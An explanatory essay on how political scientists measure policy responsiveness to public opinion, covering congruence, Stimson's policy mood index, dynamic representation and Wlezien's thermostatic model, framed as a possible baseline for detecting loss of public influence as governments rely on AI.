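# Policy responsiveness to public opinion as a baseline for measuring human influence

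## How opinion data are used to estimate influence on policy

Policy responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when public opinion changes, or differs between places where opinion differs. Political scientists have tried to measure it since the early 1960s by comparing evidence of what people want, mostly from surveys, with records of the laws governments passed, the money they spent, and the votes their legislators cast. Much of this work addresses the question of how to tell whether a public still influences its government. Regular elections aren't sufficient evidence, because officials may ignore voters between elections and voters may choose candidates for reasons that have little to do with policy. Popular policies aren't sufficient evidence either, since a government may have adopted them because its officials or a powerful industry happened to want the same thing as the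 public.

Influence here means a causal effect, which is how much policy would have differed if people's preferences had been different. Suppose a country has a minimum wage of $11 and most citizens want $11. Whether their preferences influenced the wage depends on what it would have been if they had wanted $9 or $14 and everything else about the country had been the same. Researchers can't observe that alternative, and they can't randomly assign policy preferences to whole electorates the way medical researchers randomly assign drugs to patients. Instead, they usually rely on differences in opinion that arose on their own between states, within a country over time, or between policy proposals.

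Estimates based on past differences in opinion are limited because whatever caused those differences may also have affected policy directly. The record also covers only the differences that actually occurred. If support for a programme has never moved by more than ten points, the record holds little evidence about what a government would do after a swing of forty.

### One number for a whole public

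To compare opinion with policy, researchers have to reduce millions of preferences to a single number, usually the preference of the median voter. If five citizens want minimum wages of $8, $9, $11, $14 and $15, the median voter is the one who wants $11. If everyone prefers a wage closer to their own figure, $11 beats both $10 and $12 by three votes to two. Any politician who needs a majority therefore has a reason to support $11. Enns and Wlezien, in *Group Opinion and the Study of Representation*, describe this as the common expectation in social science if all voters count equally. They add that only one position can win, so policy at the median still leaves many people without what they wanted.

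The median is insensitive to some changes in preferences. If the citizen at $15 comes to want $30, the average preference rises by $3 but the median stays the same.

Surveys usually ask whether people favour a particular proposal rather than how much of a policy they want, so researchers use the percentage in favour. When the choice is yes or no, the majority and the median voter are on the same side. But the percentage gives less information than people's preferred levels would. A citizen who supports a $12 minimum wage might want $15, or might have been nearly as happy with $11.

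### Congruence and responsiveness

With a number for opinion in hand, the simplest check is whether people get what they want. This is congruence, the agreement between policy and the preference of a majority or a group. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020), in *Measuring representation*, call it a static idea, a matter of how far apart the two sides stand at a given moment, and contrast it with the dynamic idea of responsiveness. The standard way to estimate responsiveness, which Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, traces through several decades of work, is a regression:

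$$\text{policy} = a + b \times \text{opinion} + e$$

A regression finds the straight line that runs closest to a set of points. Here each point might be a state, placed according to the minimum wage its people want and the one they have. The regression coefficient *b* is the slope of the line, meaning how many dollars higher the actual wage is where people want one dollar more. The constant *a* shifts the whole line up or down, and *e* stands for everything else that moves policy. Responsiveness is *b*. Congruence depends on all three terms, as a little rearranging makes clear:

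$$\text{policy} - \text{opinion} = a + (b - 1) \times \text{opinion} + e$$

If *a* is 0, *b* is 1 and *e* is always 0, people get exactly what they want. Otherwise, a larger *b* does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between policy and what people want. Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, illustrates this with two publics that both start with a minimum wage of $11. Each public then wants a minimum wage one dollar higher than it wanted before.

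| | Wage people want | Wage they have | *b* | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public A | $10, then $11 | $11, then $11 | 0 | none |
| Public B | $8, then $9 | $11, then $12 | 1 | $3 |

Government A's policy now matches what its citizens want, although the government did not change it. Government B changed its policy by the same dollar amount as opinion changed, but the policy is still $3 away from what its citizens want.

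Legislators' votes can track district opinion closely and still often go against the district majority. In 23 American states, citizens can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has just passed. Matsusaka collected 33 such laws from 10 states, on subjects ranging from same-sex marriage to aerial wolf hunting, and compared 4,192 legislators' votes with how their own districts later voted on the same law. Legislators sided with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An earlier version of the paper, Matsusaka (2024), breaks the results down by law and chamber, and reports *b*, which measures how strongly votes follow district opinion. California's senate voted with district majorities every time on a 2003 law about health coverage, with a *b* of 3.93. On a 1999 insurance law, the same chamber did so only 38.9 percent of the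 time, even though *b* was higher, at 4.71. This can happen when legislators from more supportive districts are more likely to vote yes, but the switch from no to yes comes at the wrong level of support. If legislators switch at 35 percent, for example, and most districts lie between 35 and 50 percent, most legislators will vote yes against their district's majority.

Matsusaka concludes that studies of representation should prefer congruence, and asks what responsiveness is meant to capture if not alignment. One answer is influence. Public A got the wage it wanted by luck. If its citizens come to want $14 and *b* stays at 0, they will still have $11. Public B is badly served, but its wage moved when its citizens' preferences did. Congruence measures whether people are getting what they want. To judge whether their wanting it makes a difference, *b* is the place to start, but by itself it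 is only an association. Leaders may have persuaded the public to want what they already planned to do, or a third factor may have moved both opinion and policy.

The terms used in this literature can be misleading. In 1963, Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared opinion in congressional districts with their representatives' votes, and used "congruence" for what most researchers now call responsiveness. Many authors still use "responsiveness" as though it meant influence.

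### How to read an estimate

Across all the votes Matsusaka studied, *b* was 1.08. A legislator was about 11 percentage points more likely to have voted for a law in a district where support for it was 10 points higher.

That figure combines comparisons between districts voting on the same law with comparisons between laws. A control variable is an extra term in the regression that holds another difference constant. Matsusaka added controls for each law in each chamber, which confines the comparison to colleagues voting on the same bill. Using the same votes, *b* more than doubled, to 2.93 in lower houses and 2.66 in upper houses.

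Controls can also remove too much. Matsusaka ran the same regression separately for each party, which holds party constant, and *b* fell back to 1.06 among Democrats and 1.09 among Republicans. Much of the link between districts and votes therefore seems to come from which party a district elects. If people choose a party for its policies, controlling for party removes one of the main ways they exert influence. If they choose it for other reasons, such as family loyalty, the control removes a coincidence that would otherwise be counted as influence. The regression can't show which is true, so the choice of controls always depends on an assumption about how influence works.

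Estimates vary by chance from sample to sample, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. As a rule of thumb, the data are compatible with values within about two standard errors of the estimate. Matsusaka tested whether *b* could predict congruence across 66 combinations of law and chamber, and got a coefficient of 0.83 with a standard error of 1.34. The plausible range therefore runs from roughly −1.9 to 3.5, so the relationship could be positive, negative or zero. Differences in *b* accounted for 0.6 percent of the variation in congruence. Even a small standard error would not have made the estimate causal, because the standard error doesn't account for bias from a missing control or from a common cause of opinion and policy.

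### Three ways of comparing

Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and influence*, sorts the research into three designs. They differ in where they find their differences in opinion.

The most common method is to compare places. Researchers test whether states or legislative districts with more liberal opinion have more liberal policies, or representatives who vote more liberally. Gilens reports that such studies typically find strong correlations between what constituents want and how legislators vote. This method has the advantage that there are many places to compare, and at any one time they share the same national economy and president. But places differ in much besides opinion. A state whose residents want more school spending may also be richer, and so able to spend more regardless of opinion. Researchers can control only for the differences they have measured.

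Following one country over time keeps its constitution and geography mostly constant. Gilens gives the example of checking whether spending on space exploration falls when public support for it declines. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied many changes of this sort and found that opinion and policy moved in the same direction fairly often, especially on prominent issues and after large shifts in opinion. This design also shows the order of events, which helps in working out what caused what. Its weakness is that it provides few observations. Forty years of annual surveys give forty data points, and neighbouring years are so alike that these hold less information than forty separate cases would. Two series that both drift upwards for unrelated reasons can also look closely connected.

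The remaining design compares many proposals. Researchers check, for example, whether a cut in space spending follows within a few years when the public wants one. Alan Monroe applied this approach to American policy and found only modest agreement between opinion and policy in the 1960s and 1970s, and less in the 1980s and 1990s. Gilens worked on a larger scale, using survey questions on 1,779 possible policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checking whether each change came about within four years. Here *b* is the increase in the chance of adoption associated with higher support. The design provides many cases, and because surveys record respondents' incomes, researchers can also study whose support counts. But popular and unpopular proposals may also differ in cost, in legal difficulty and in who lobbies against them, so the comparison does not directly show what would have happened to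 the same proposal had more people liked it. It also covers only the ideas that pollsters thought worth asking about.

The coefficients from these designs are in different units and measure somewhat different things. A *b* of 0.5 might mean that the minimum wage is fifty cents higher for each additional dollar people want, or that a bill's chance of passing is half a percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of support. A lower coefficient in a later study is therefore not evidence that the public has lost influence, unless the study repeats the earlier design with the same measures.

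### What the estimates are wanted for

Estimates of responsiveness might also help detect whether people are losing influence as governments come to rely heavily on AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over states, economies and culture without any sudden takeover, as AI systems replace them in the work on which those institutions depend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on taxing their labour, even if voting continued as before. To detect such a loss, Kulveit and colleagues call for political metrics, including the complexity of legislation, the role of AI systems in forming policy, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. They don't work out how to calculate the last of these, and they concede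 that many of the systems in question have no external reference point. Responsiveness research is the closest thing to a ready-made measure. Congruence would be a poor one, because a government could keep supplying what people want long after their preferences had stopped affecting its decisions. Studies of individual users measure something else. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, examined conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were handing over their own judgement, not for changes in the public's influence over institutions.

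Scudder and Grillos, a political theorist and an empirical political scientist, ask what observed responsiveness should be compared with. They reject zero as the reference point, because some agreement will arise from citizens and representatives wanting the same things. They also reject full congruence, since a majority may want to strip a minority of its rights. They think responsiveness figures are most useful for comparing countries, issues, groups or periods. Using a baseline means comparing periods, which requires some agreement on how much influence the public had in the earlier one. The three most influential answers differ considerably. Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, hold that policy follows the public's overall leaning, both because elections change who governs and because politicians anticipate the next election. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public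 as Thermostat*, holds that government supplies more of what people ask for and people then ask for less. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page hold that policy follows affluent citizens and organised groups, and that the average citizen's wishes have almost no influence where they differ from theirs. Enns attributes this conclusion to a flaw in the method.

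## The case that policy follows the public's mood

Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson give the most optimistic of the three answers. They hold that when Americans as a whole become more liberal or more conservative, federal policy later moves in the same direction. They call this dynamic representation. In this American usage, "liberal" means wanting government to do more, for instance about health care or poverty, and "conservative" means wanting it to do less.

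Most people know little about policy, but Erikson, Mackuen and Stimson (2001) argue in *Public Opinion and Policy Making*, a chapter of *The Macro Polity*, that a public can behave more sensibly than its typical member. They concede that anyone who generalised from the typical voter would expect the public to have no influence over policy. Erikson (2012), in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level*, explains that people who misjudge the state of the country err in different directions, so many of their errors cancel out in an average. People who pay no attention to politics mostly keep the opinions they have, so changes in the average come mainly from those who do pay attention. A small shift can be enough to change who governs. Republicans took back the House of Representatives in 2010 after a shift of 8 percentage points in the national vote, or about one voter in twelve.

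The part about attention may be wrong. In *Policy Mood and Political Sophistication*, Enns and Kellstedt divided respondents to a long-running American survey by education and vocabulary score, and compared the groups' answers to 31 policy questions from 1972 to 2004. The groups generally changed their opinions at the same time, in the same direction and by about the same amount. Enns and Kellstedt think this is because nearly everyone, including people who know little about politics, notices whether the economy is getting better or worse and adjusts what they want from government accordingly. If so, opinion shifts across the whole public, which strengthens the democratic side of the argument. It also means a policy that follows one group will appear to follow all of them.

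### How Stimson measures mood

To test whether policy follows opinion over decades, researchers need a yearly measure of what the public wants. But pollsters ask about whatever is in the news, drop the question when interest fades, and sometimes revive it ten years later. In *Policy Moods*, Stimson and Coggins count nearly 400 questions on domestic policy, which pollsters asked almost 8,000 times over 70 years, or about 20 times per question. Researchers can't just average each year's answers, because the average would drop whenever pollsters switched from a popular proposal to an unpopular one, even if nobody had changed their mind.

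Stimson's index, policy mood, gets around this by comparing each question only with itself. The first step is to sort the answers into liberal, conservative and neutral. In an example Stimson gave in Mother Jones' *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019), 26 percent strongly support a health care law, 24 percent support it, 10 percent are neutral, 20 percent oppose it and 20 percent strongly oppose it. That makes 50 percent liberal and 40 percent conservative, so the liberal share without the neutral answers is 50 out of 90, or about 56 percent. Someone who moves from support to strong support doesn't change this figure, so mood measures how many people lean each way but not how strongly they lean.

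The next step is to take ratios. In this invented example, pollsters asked three questions in the 1970s, but none of them every year. The first three rows give the percentage of liberal answers.

| | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 50 | 55 | | |
| Taxes | | 20 | 22 | |
| Schools | | | 60 | 54 |
| Simple average | 50 | 37.5 | 41 | 54 |
| Index from ratios | 100 | 110 | 121 | 108.9 |

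The simple average plunges in 1972, although liberal answers to the only question that pollsters had asked before went up. The ratio method starts from an arbitrary 100 in 1970. Liberal answers on health insurance rose from 50 to 55, a ratio of 1.10, so the index for 1972 is 110. Taxes are a much less popular cause, but their ratio between 1972 and 1974 is also 1.10, which takes the index to 121. The fall on schools, a ratio of 0.90, brings it down to 108.9. In symbols, for a question with a liberal share of *x* in an earlier year *s* and a later year *t*:

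$$\text{index}_t = \text{index}_s \times \frac{x_t}{x_s}$$

Real data contain many questions that link the same two years, often with somewhat different ratios, and these have to be combined. *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion* (Stimson, 2017) describes a procedure that builds each year's estimate on the ones before it. The algorithm then gives more weight to questions whose ups and downs closely match those of this provisional index, recomputes the index, and repeats the process until the weights settle. To find out how much the result depends on which data happened to be available, Stimson recomputes the index many times on random resamples (bootstrapping). Stimson's *Documentation for the Dyad Ratios Algorithm* likens the resulting index to a factor score, a single number that summarises what many variables have in common.

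The published index can be read as a percentage, so a score of 69 for 2018 means that on a typical question that year, about 69 percent of those who took a side chose the liberal one. A question can be a good guide to mood even if most people give the conservative answer. For example, hardly any Americans tell the polling company Gallup that their income taxes are too low, and a majority usually call them too high. But as Stimson told Mother Jones, the share who find them about right rises and falls with liberal answers to other questions.

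Political scientists have proposed other ways to do this. McGann (2014), in *Estimating the Political Center*, objects that the ratios don't rest on any account of how individuals answer survey questions. His alternative assumes that the chance of a liberal answer depends on where a person stands and how far to the left the question is pitched. The main findings on dynamic representation still rest on Stimson's version, which remains easy to use. CRAN's *DyadRatios* (2026), a free software package released in May 2026, runs the procedure on any survey series a researcher supplies, by year, quarter, month or day.

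The mood index gives more weight to questions on which opinion moves together, so an issue on which opinion moves separately barely affects the index. A finding that policy follows mood therefore applies only to this shared movement in opinion.

### Replacing officials and anticipating elections

Mood can affect policy through elections in two ways. Voters may replace officials. A public that has turned liberal, for example, elects more Democrats, who then pass more liberal policies. Officials may also change their positions before the next election. A senator who wants to keep her seat and notices that her state is turning liberal has a reason to vote more liberally now. Stimson and colleagues call this rational anticipation. When it succeeds, the senator wins again, so the election results don't show the voters' influence. Low turnover in a legislature is therefore poor evidence that voters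 have no influence over it.

Replacement works only if mood affects who wins. Erikson predicts the Democratic share of the presidential vote from three variables: mood, the balance between people who call themselves Democrats and Republicans, and how liberal the two party platforms are on average. These accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the vote across the 12 elections from 1952 to 1996. When Erikson added the next three elections, the figure dropped to 70 percent. That is still high, and it is probably the better guide, because three variables can fit 12 elections closely partly by luck. Adding the state of the economy to these variables did not improve the prediction. Erikson suggests that a good economy helps the governing party mainly by winning people over to it, which the party balance already reflects.

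To separate replacement from anticipation, Stimson and colleagues modelled policy as depending on both. A simplified version takes two equations, in which *party* is the Democratic share of seats:

$$\text{party}_t = k + d \times \text{mood}_{t-1} + u_t$$

$$\text{policy}_t = a + b \times \text{mood}_{t-1} + c \times \text{party}_t + e_t$$

The coefficient *d* is how many more seats Democrats hold after mood becomes one point more liberal, and *c* is how much more liberal policy is for each additional Democratic seat. Their product, *cd*, is the effect of replacement. The coefficient *b* is the link between mood and policy when the party balance stays the same, which Stimson and colleagues attribute to anticipation. The total response is *b* + *cd*. Suppose a one-point rise in mood gives Democrats two more seats and each seat makes policy 0.2 points more liberal. Replacement then contributes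 0.4. If *b* is 0.6, the total is 1, and more than half of the response would have happened without any change in seats. If replacement were the only mechanism, *b* would fall to zero once party was added to the equation.

Controlling for party is more informative here than in Matsusaka's study of legislators' votes, where it was unclear whether the control removed influence or coincidence. The equation for party lets the total include the public's influence through elections. This still assumes that mood caused the change in seats.

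Stimson and colleagues compiled several indicators of how liberal the actions of the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court were, including the positions taken by the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court. They found that policy responded to changes in public opinion in each institution, and also in a combined analysis of government as a whole. The size of the response and the mechanism behind it varied between institutions, as the Constitution would lead one to expect. House members face voters every two years, presidents every four and senators every six. Justices are never elected, so elections affect the Court through the presidents who nominate justices and the senators who confirm them. Replacing justices is a slow way for opinion to affect the Court, because vacancies come up irregularly and a justice may serve for thirty years.

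The coefficient *b* may not measure only anticipation. When primary voters replace a moderate Republican with a conservative one, the Democratic share of seats stays the same, so the equation would count any resulting change in policy as anticipation. Officials may also move with the public because they live in the same country and react to the same events, without thinking about the next election. Policy would then track opinion without responding to it.

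Erikson points out that anticipation also depends on politicians wanting re-election, and on enough voters noticing what Congress does for its actions to win or lose votes. If either condition failed, politicians could defy opinion between elections, and the public could only respond by choosing between the parties. Erikson's evidence that enough voters do notice is that mood tends to turn conservative after Congress passes liberal laws, and liberal after it passes conservative ones.

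### Counting major laws

The indicators in the 1995 study cover what officials did, but officials can act liberally without changing much. For example, a bill can pass one chamber and die in the other. In *The Macro Polity*, Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson turned to laws that Congress passed. They used a list of important laws compiled by the political scientist David Mayhew, and subtracted the number of conservative laws from the number of liberal ones in each two-year Congress from 1953–54 to 1995–96. They later extended the series through the presidency of George W. Bush.

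The average Congress produced a net of about five major liberal laws. In this analysis, laws are changes in policy and mood is the demand for change, so a steady, moderately liberal mood goes with a steady flow of liberal laws, which accumulate over the years.

Erikson finds that the laws follow mood with a delay. The pattern is clearest when he groups the years by presidential term and matches each term's laws with mood in the term before. For example, he pairs the laws of 1965–68, when Lyndon Johnson created public health insurance for the old and the poor, with mood in 1961–64. He estimates that each percentage point of change in mood eventually leads to about three major laws. Mood still matters after he controls for the party composition of government, so both replacement and anticipation appear to contribute.

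Suppose mood becomes four points more liberal during one presidential term, so that on a typical survey question about four more people in every hundred who take a side choose the liberal answer. The estimate implies a change of about 4 × 3 = 12 in the net number of liberal laws, which is liberal laws minus conservative ones. The average net number for a term, which contains two Congresses, is about ten. If the whole effect arrived in the next term, the net number would rise from 10 to 22. After a four-point conservative shift, it would fall from 10 to −2, or slightly more conservative laws than liberal ones. A rise of twelve could mean twelve more liberal laws, twelve fewer conservative laws, or a mixture.

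These would be large effects for such a small change in opinion, and there are reasons for caution. The comparison by presidential term has only thirteen observations, the terms that ended between 1956 and 2004. Each law on the list counts the same, however large or small the programme it created. Something else could also have moved both mood and laws, which is why some critics think the link is spurious.

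Erikson reports that laws under George W. Bush became much more conservative than the change in mood would have predicted. He suggests that unmet demand for liberal policy then built up and helped elect Barack Obama in 2008. If so, the public's influence was delayed rather than lost. But a theory that allows long delays is hard to refute, because almost any failure to respond can be described as a response that hasn't arrived yet. Setting a maximum delay in advance would help make the theory usable as a baseline. Erikson's own four-year lag is the obvious choice, and by that standard policy under Bush failed to respond to public opinion.

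Another demanding case may be under way. Stimson's *Data*, the web page where he publishes the index, covered 1952 to 2024 after a July 2025 update. According to the Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019), mood in 2018 was the most liberal yet recorded, slightly above the previous high in 1961. Past experience suggested that mood would turn conservative once a Democrat was president. Tesler (2025) reports in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood* that it instead stayed near its record liberal level throughout Joe Biden's presidency.

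With a four-year lag, a very liberal mood in 2021–24 should lead to an unusually large number of liberal laws in 2025–28. Donald Trump's election in 2024 makes replacement unlikely to produce them, so the public's mood would have to work mostly through anticipation. The early signs for this prediction weren't promising. Tesler wrote in October 2025 that cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, would take effect over the next three years unless Congress acted. Three-quarters of adults in a poll that July had opposed the cuts. One term can't settle the matter, and neither could Bush's, but if the laws of 2025–28 turn out to be conservative on balance, the estimate of three laws per point will look much less dependable than it did in 2002.

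### Eighty years of evidence from the states

The American states offer many more cases than the national record. In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, Caughey and Warshaw (2017) measured how liberal each state's public and policies were from 1936 to 2014, and tested whether opinion in a state predicted later changes in its policies. This design compares states, which share a national economy and a president, and also follows them over time. Because the test is for later changes in policy, a state whose public and policies have always been liberal doesn't count as evidence of a response.

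Caughey and Warshaw found that more liberal publics later got more liberal policies on economic issues, and even more so on social ones. The response was gradual, with small adjustments adding up to large policy changes over many years.

A common way to describe this kind of process is with an equation in which policy keeps most of its previous value and moves part of the way towards a new one:

$$\text{policy}_t = \rho \times \text{policy}_{t-1} + \beta \times \text{opinion}_{t-1}$$

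A lasting one-point change in opinion moves policy by *β* at first and by *β*/(1 − *ρ*) eventually. If, for illustration, *ρ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.1, policy moves a tenth of a point in the first year and a full point eventually. About a third of the change has happened after four years, half after seven and nearly nine-tenths after twenty. In a system like this, Gilens's four-year window would miss most of the eventual response, and someone who looked only at the first year might conclude that the public had hardly any influence.

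Slow adjustment can also hide a loss of public influence. If that influence vanished tomorrow, policies would still reflect the opinions of past decades for a long time, and a simple comparison of states would still show a strong relationship between opinion and policy. The loss would be visible only in the newest policy changes.

In the state results, party control of government appeared to account for only a fraction of the response. Caughey and Warshaw infer that much of the response came from officials who stayed in office and adapted, contrary to the conventional view that voters get new policies mainly by electing new people. This fits with anticipation, but the earlier caution applies here too, because party control doesn't change when one Democrat replaces a less liberal one.

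Responsiveness did not seem to depend on direct democracy, such as letting citizens put laws to a vote, or on campaign finance rules, although reformers often recommend both. It did increase over time, which makes it hard to set a single baseline for citizens' influence. A baseline taken from the states of the 1940s would be lower than one taken from the states of the 2000s, so a later decline might only return responsiveness to a level that was ordinary a few decades earlier.

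### One index for many issues

A critic might say that people hold opinions on specific issues, not on "government" in general. They want more spent on schools and less on foreign aid, or they support gun control and oppose immigration. Policy could follow a single left–right index and still go against the public on many of the issues the index covers.

Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson gave an answer in *Opinion and Policy* (1994), before they published the full study. They point out that officials make choices far more detailed than anything most citizens have a real preference about, such as the wording of a clause in a highway bill. But many people have a meaningful view on whether government should do more or less about a problem, and changes in those views over time express real beliefs. Officials who feel bound by the general direction of opinion will also let it affect their detailed choices.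 On this argument, a general index is the right measure because the general direction is what the public can communicate.

The argument works only if opinions on different issues move together. Stimson (2012), in *On the Meaning & Measurement of Mood*, checked this by looking for more than one dimension in the survey data. He found two, one economic and one cultural, but they were very highly correlated over time, so a single index loses little information about the broad movement. The check matters because the algorithm gives more weight to shared movement, and it would have been more worrying if he had simply assumed a single dimension.

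A single measure of public mood does not capture how opinion moves on every issue. *Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018) constructs 66 separate measures of mood, each for a particular policy. Opinion moved back and forth in the familiar way on issues where the parties regularly oppose each other. It behaved differently on issues that don't divide the parties, and on others where it changed outright instead of cycling. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues) attributes the usual pattern to how easily people can read party cues. On most welfare policies, people can guess which way policy is heading from which party holds the White House. Atkinson and colleagues find that this explanation fits most of the issues they studied, but not a sizeable minority. That is good support for using mood as a summary of the main conflict between the parties,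 though not of opinion on every issue.

Caughey and Warshaw measured economic and social opinion separately and found that state policy responded to both, so the link between opinion and policy doesn't seem to be an artefact of pooling unrelated questions. But which issues belong together can change. Tesler describes how Americans moved to the right on immigration from 2020 to 2024 while their support for government services and public health care stayed close to its record high. Someone who followed only the overall index would have seen a steadily liberal public and missed the shift that made immigration a much stronger issue for Trump in 2024 than in 2020.

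## The case that public and policy adjust to each other like a thermostat

Most of the questions behind Stimson's index ask whether government should do more or less than it does now. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $14 will answer "more" when the wage is $11 and "less" when it is $16, without having changed their mind. If the public starts asking for less, it may have turned conservative, or it may already have what it wanted. Wlezien built a model that separates these two explanations. It treats the public like a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off once it is warm enough.

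Wlezien averaged demand for more spending across five social programmes and found that the average had a correlation of 0.97 with Stimson's index of policy mood. So the index seems mostly to measure whether people want more than they are getting, rather than how much they want.

### Preferred levels and relative preferences

In the model, *P* is the current level of a policy and *P\** is the level that the median member of the public prefers. The difference between them is the relative preference, *R*:

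$$R_t = P^*_t - P_t$$

The subscript *t* marks the year. If the median person wants a wage of $14 and the wage is $11, *R* is $3. Subtracting last year's equation from this year's gives the version that Wlezien tests, in which Δ means the change since the year before:

$$\Delta R_t = \Delta P^*_t - \Delta P_t$$

If the wage rises by $2 and people still want $14, *R* falls from 3 to 1. If people also come to want $16 that year, *R* stays at 3, and a poll would show no change even though both the wage and the wage people want had risen.

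Pollsters rarely ask for *P\**. Few people could say how many billions they want the country to spend on defence, and Wlezien thinks that expecting them to have a figure in mind would "border on the absurd". Pollsters usually ask whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount. People can answer without knowing the budget, but they do so by comparing what they want with what they think they have, so the question measures *R*. Wlezien turns the answers into net support, the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much". If 50 percent say too little and 20 percent say too much, net support is +30.

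Researchers therefore have to use a stand-in for *P\**, meaning something they can measure that ought to change how much people want. They also have to allow for different units, because net support is in percentage points and policy is in dollars. With *W* for the stand-in, the equation becomes:

$$\Delta R_t = a + \beta_1 \Delta W_t + \beta_2 \Delta P_t + e_t$$

Thermostatic feedback means that *β₂* is negative, so that people ask for less after government supplies more.

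That equation covers only the public. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, pair it with one for government:

$$\Delta P_t = c + \beta_3 R_{t-1} + \beta_4 Z_t + u_t$$

*Z* stands for other influences on policy, such as which party governs. If *β₃* is positive, spending grows faster after years when the public wanted more. The equation uses the previous year's opinion because governments settle most of a year's budget the year before.

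Only *β₃* directly concerns the public's influence over policy. But Soroka and Wlezien argue that *β₂* matters too, because politicians have little reason to follow public opinion if the public wouldn't notice whether they did.

### What a responsive government looks like in the polls

Suppose policy and preferences are measured in the same units and start out equal. The level the public wants then rises permanently by 10 units, and each year the government closes 30 percent of the remaining gap.

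| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the public wants | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Increase it has received | 0 | 3 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Gap (*R*) | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Gap if government ignores the public | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

After *n* years the gap is 10 × 0.7ⁿ. Someone who saw only the polls would see demand for more drop from 10 to under 2 and might conclude that the public had lost interest, though it still wants the full 10. Comparing the polls with policy in the same year would be even more misleading. Demand falls by exactly as much as policy rises, so the two have a perfect negative correlation even though the government does nothing except follow the public. The government equation therefore relates the *change* in policy to *earlier* demand.

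Flat demand is ambiguous too. In the last row, it stays at 10 because the government does nothing. But it would also stay at 10 if the public's preferred level rose by 3 units a year and the government closed 30 percent of the 10-unit gap each year by adding 3 units. The polls would look the same in both countries, although only the second government is giving the public more every year.

American welfare spending appears to be a case of the second kind. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, note that spending rose over the decades while demand for more stayed fairly level. Since Americans normally respond to higher welfare spending by asking for less, their preferred level of spending must have risen too. Wlezien and Soroka attribute the rise in preferred spending to economic conditions, with growing income inequality holding it back somewhat.

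In the same example, a loss of influence would increase public demand for more spending. If the government started closing only 10 percent of the gap each year, the gap would grow until 10 percent of it equalled 3 units, which happens at 30. But the gap would also grow to 30 if the government stayed as responsive as before and the public's preferred level began rising by 9 units a year. The yearly increase in spending distinguishes the two cases, because it drops from 3 units to 1 before recovering in the first and rises from 3 to 9 in the second. Polls that ask whether people want "more" or "less" are of little use as a warning sign unless someone reads them alongside what government did.

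### Defence and social spending in the United States

Wlezien's 1995 study tested the public's side of the model on the American federal budget. He measured policy by the yearly percentage change, after inflation, in appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises. His data on opinion came mostly from the General Social Survey, a national survey that has asked the same spending questions since 1973.

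For defence, the stand-in for *P\** was hostility to the Soviet Union. Surveys asked people to rate "Russia" on a scale from −5 to 5, and Wlezien subtracted the percentage who liked it from the percentage who disliked it. People who feel more threatened should want a larger military whatever its current size. With *D* for net dislike and *A* for the percentage rise in appropriations, the 15 yearly observations from 1977 to 1991 gave:

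$$\Delta R_t = 11.53 + 0.66\,\Delta D_t + 0.60\,\Delta D_{t-1} - 2.70\,A_t$$

A lasting 10-point rise in dislike of the Soviet Union added 6.6 points to net support for defence spending in the same year and another 6 the next. A 1 percent rise in appropriations lowered net support by 2.7 points. The constant means net support would have risen by about 11.5 points a year if nothing else changed, so appropriations had to grow by 11.53 ÷ 2.70, or about 4.3 percent a year, to keep it level. If appropriations grew by 5 percent, net support fell by about 2 points.

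Fifteen observations are very few for an equation with four coefficients, but this result held up well. The estimate of 2.70 has a standard error of 0.41. To test whether Ronald Reagan's military build-up was responsible for the whole pattern, Wlezien dropped 1981 and 1982, the years with the largest increases, and the estimate fell only to 2.46. Adding three earlier years gave 2.26.

A strongly negative estimate can't be explained by politicians responding to public demand, which is a common objection. If politicians raise spending when the public wants more, that by itself makes spending and demand rise together, which would push the coefficient upwards and make the feedback harder to detect.

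Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett looked for the same feedback in 1992 and did not find it. Wlezien attributes this partly to timing. Most of the public's reaction to a defence budget was visible in polls taken in December, soon after Congress had passed it and well before the military spent the money. Hartley and Russett averaged polls over whole calendar years, which mixed opinion from before the budget passed with opinion from after it.

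The results for social spending were much weaker. Wlezien pooled five programmes (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) over 15 years, which gave 75 observations. The stand-in was a survey question on whether Americans expected good times or widespread unemployment over the next five years, because earlier research had found that people want more from government when they are optimistic about the economy. More optimism raised demand, but about half the effect disappeared the following year.

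People hardly reacted to changes in each programme's own budget. A 1 percent rise in a programme's appropriations lowered net support for it by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Welfare was the exception, at 0.14 points. But when Wlezien used the total for all five programmes, a 1 percent rise lowered net support by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.04. He attributes this to people hearing that Reagan was cutting "social programs" without learning which ones. Even demand for welfare spending responded more to the total than to the welfare budget.

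The defence figure is 15 times larger. Part of the reason may be that defence budgets get more attention in the news, and Wlezien notes that demand for social spending was much steadier. Better-educated people reacted more strongly than others to social budgets, whereas everyone reacted to defence budgets. Wlezien found no reliable feedback for crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

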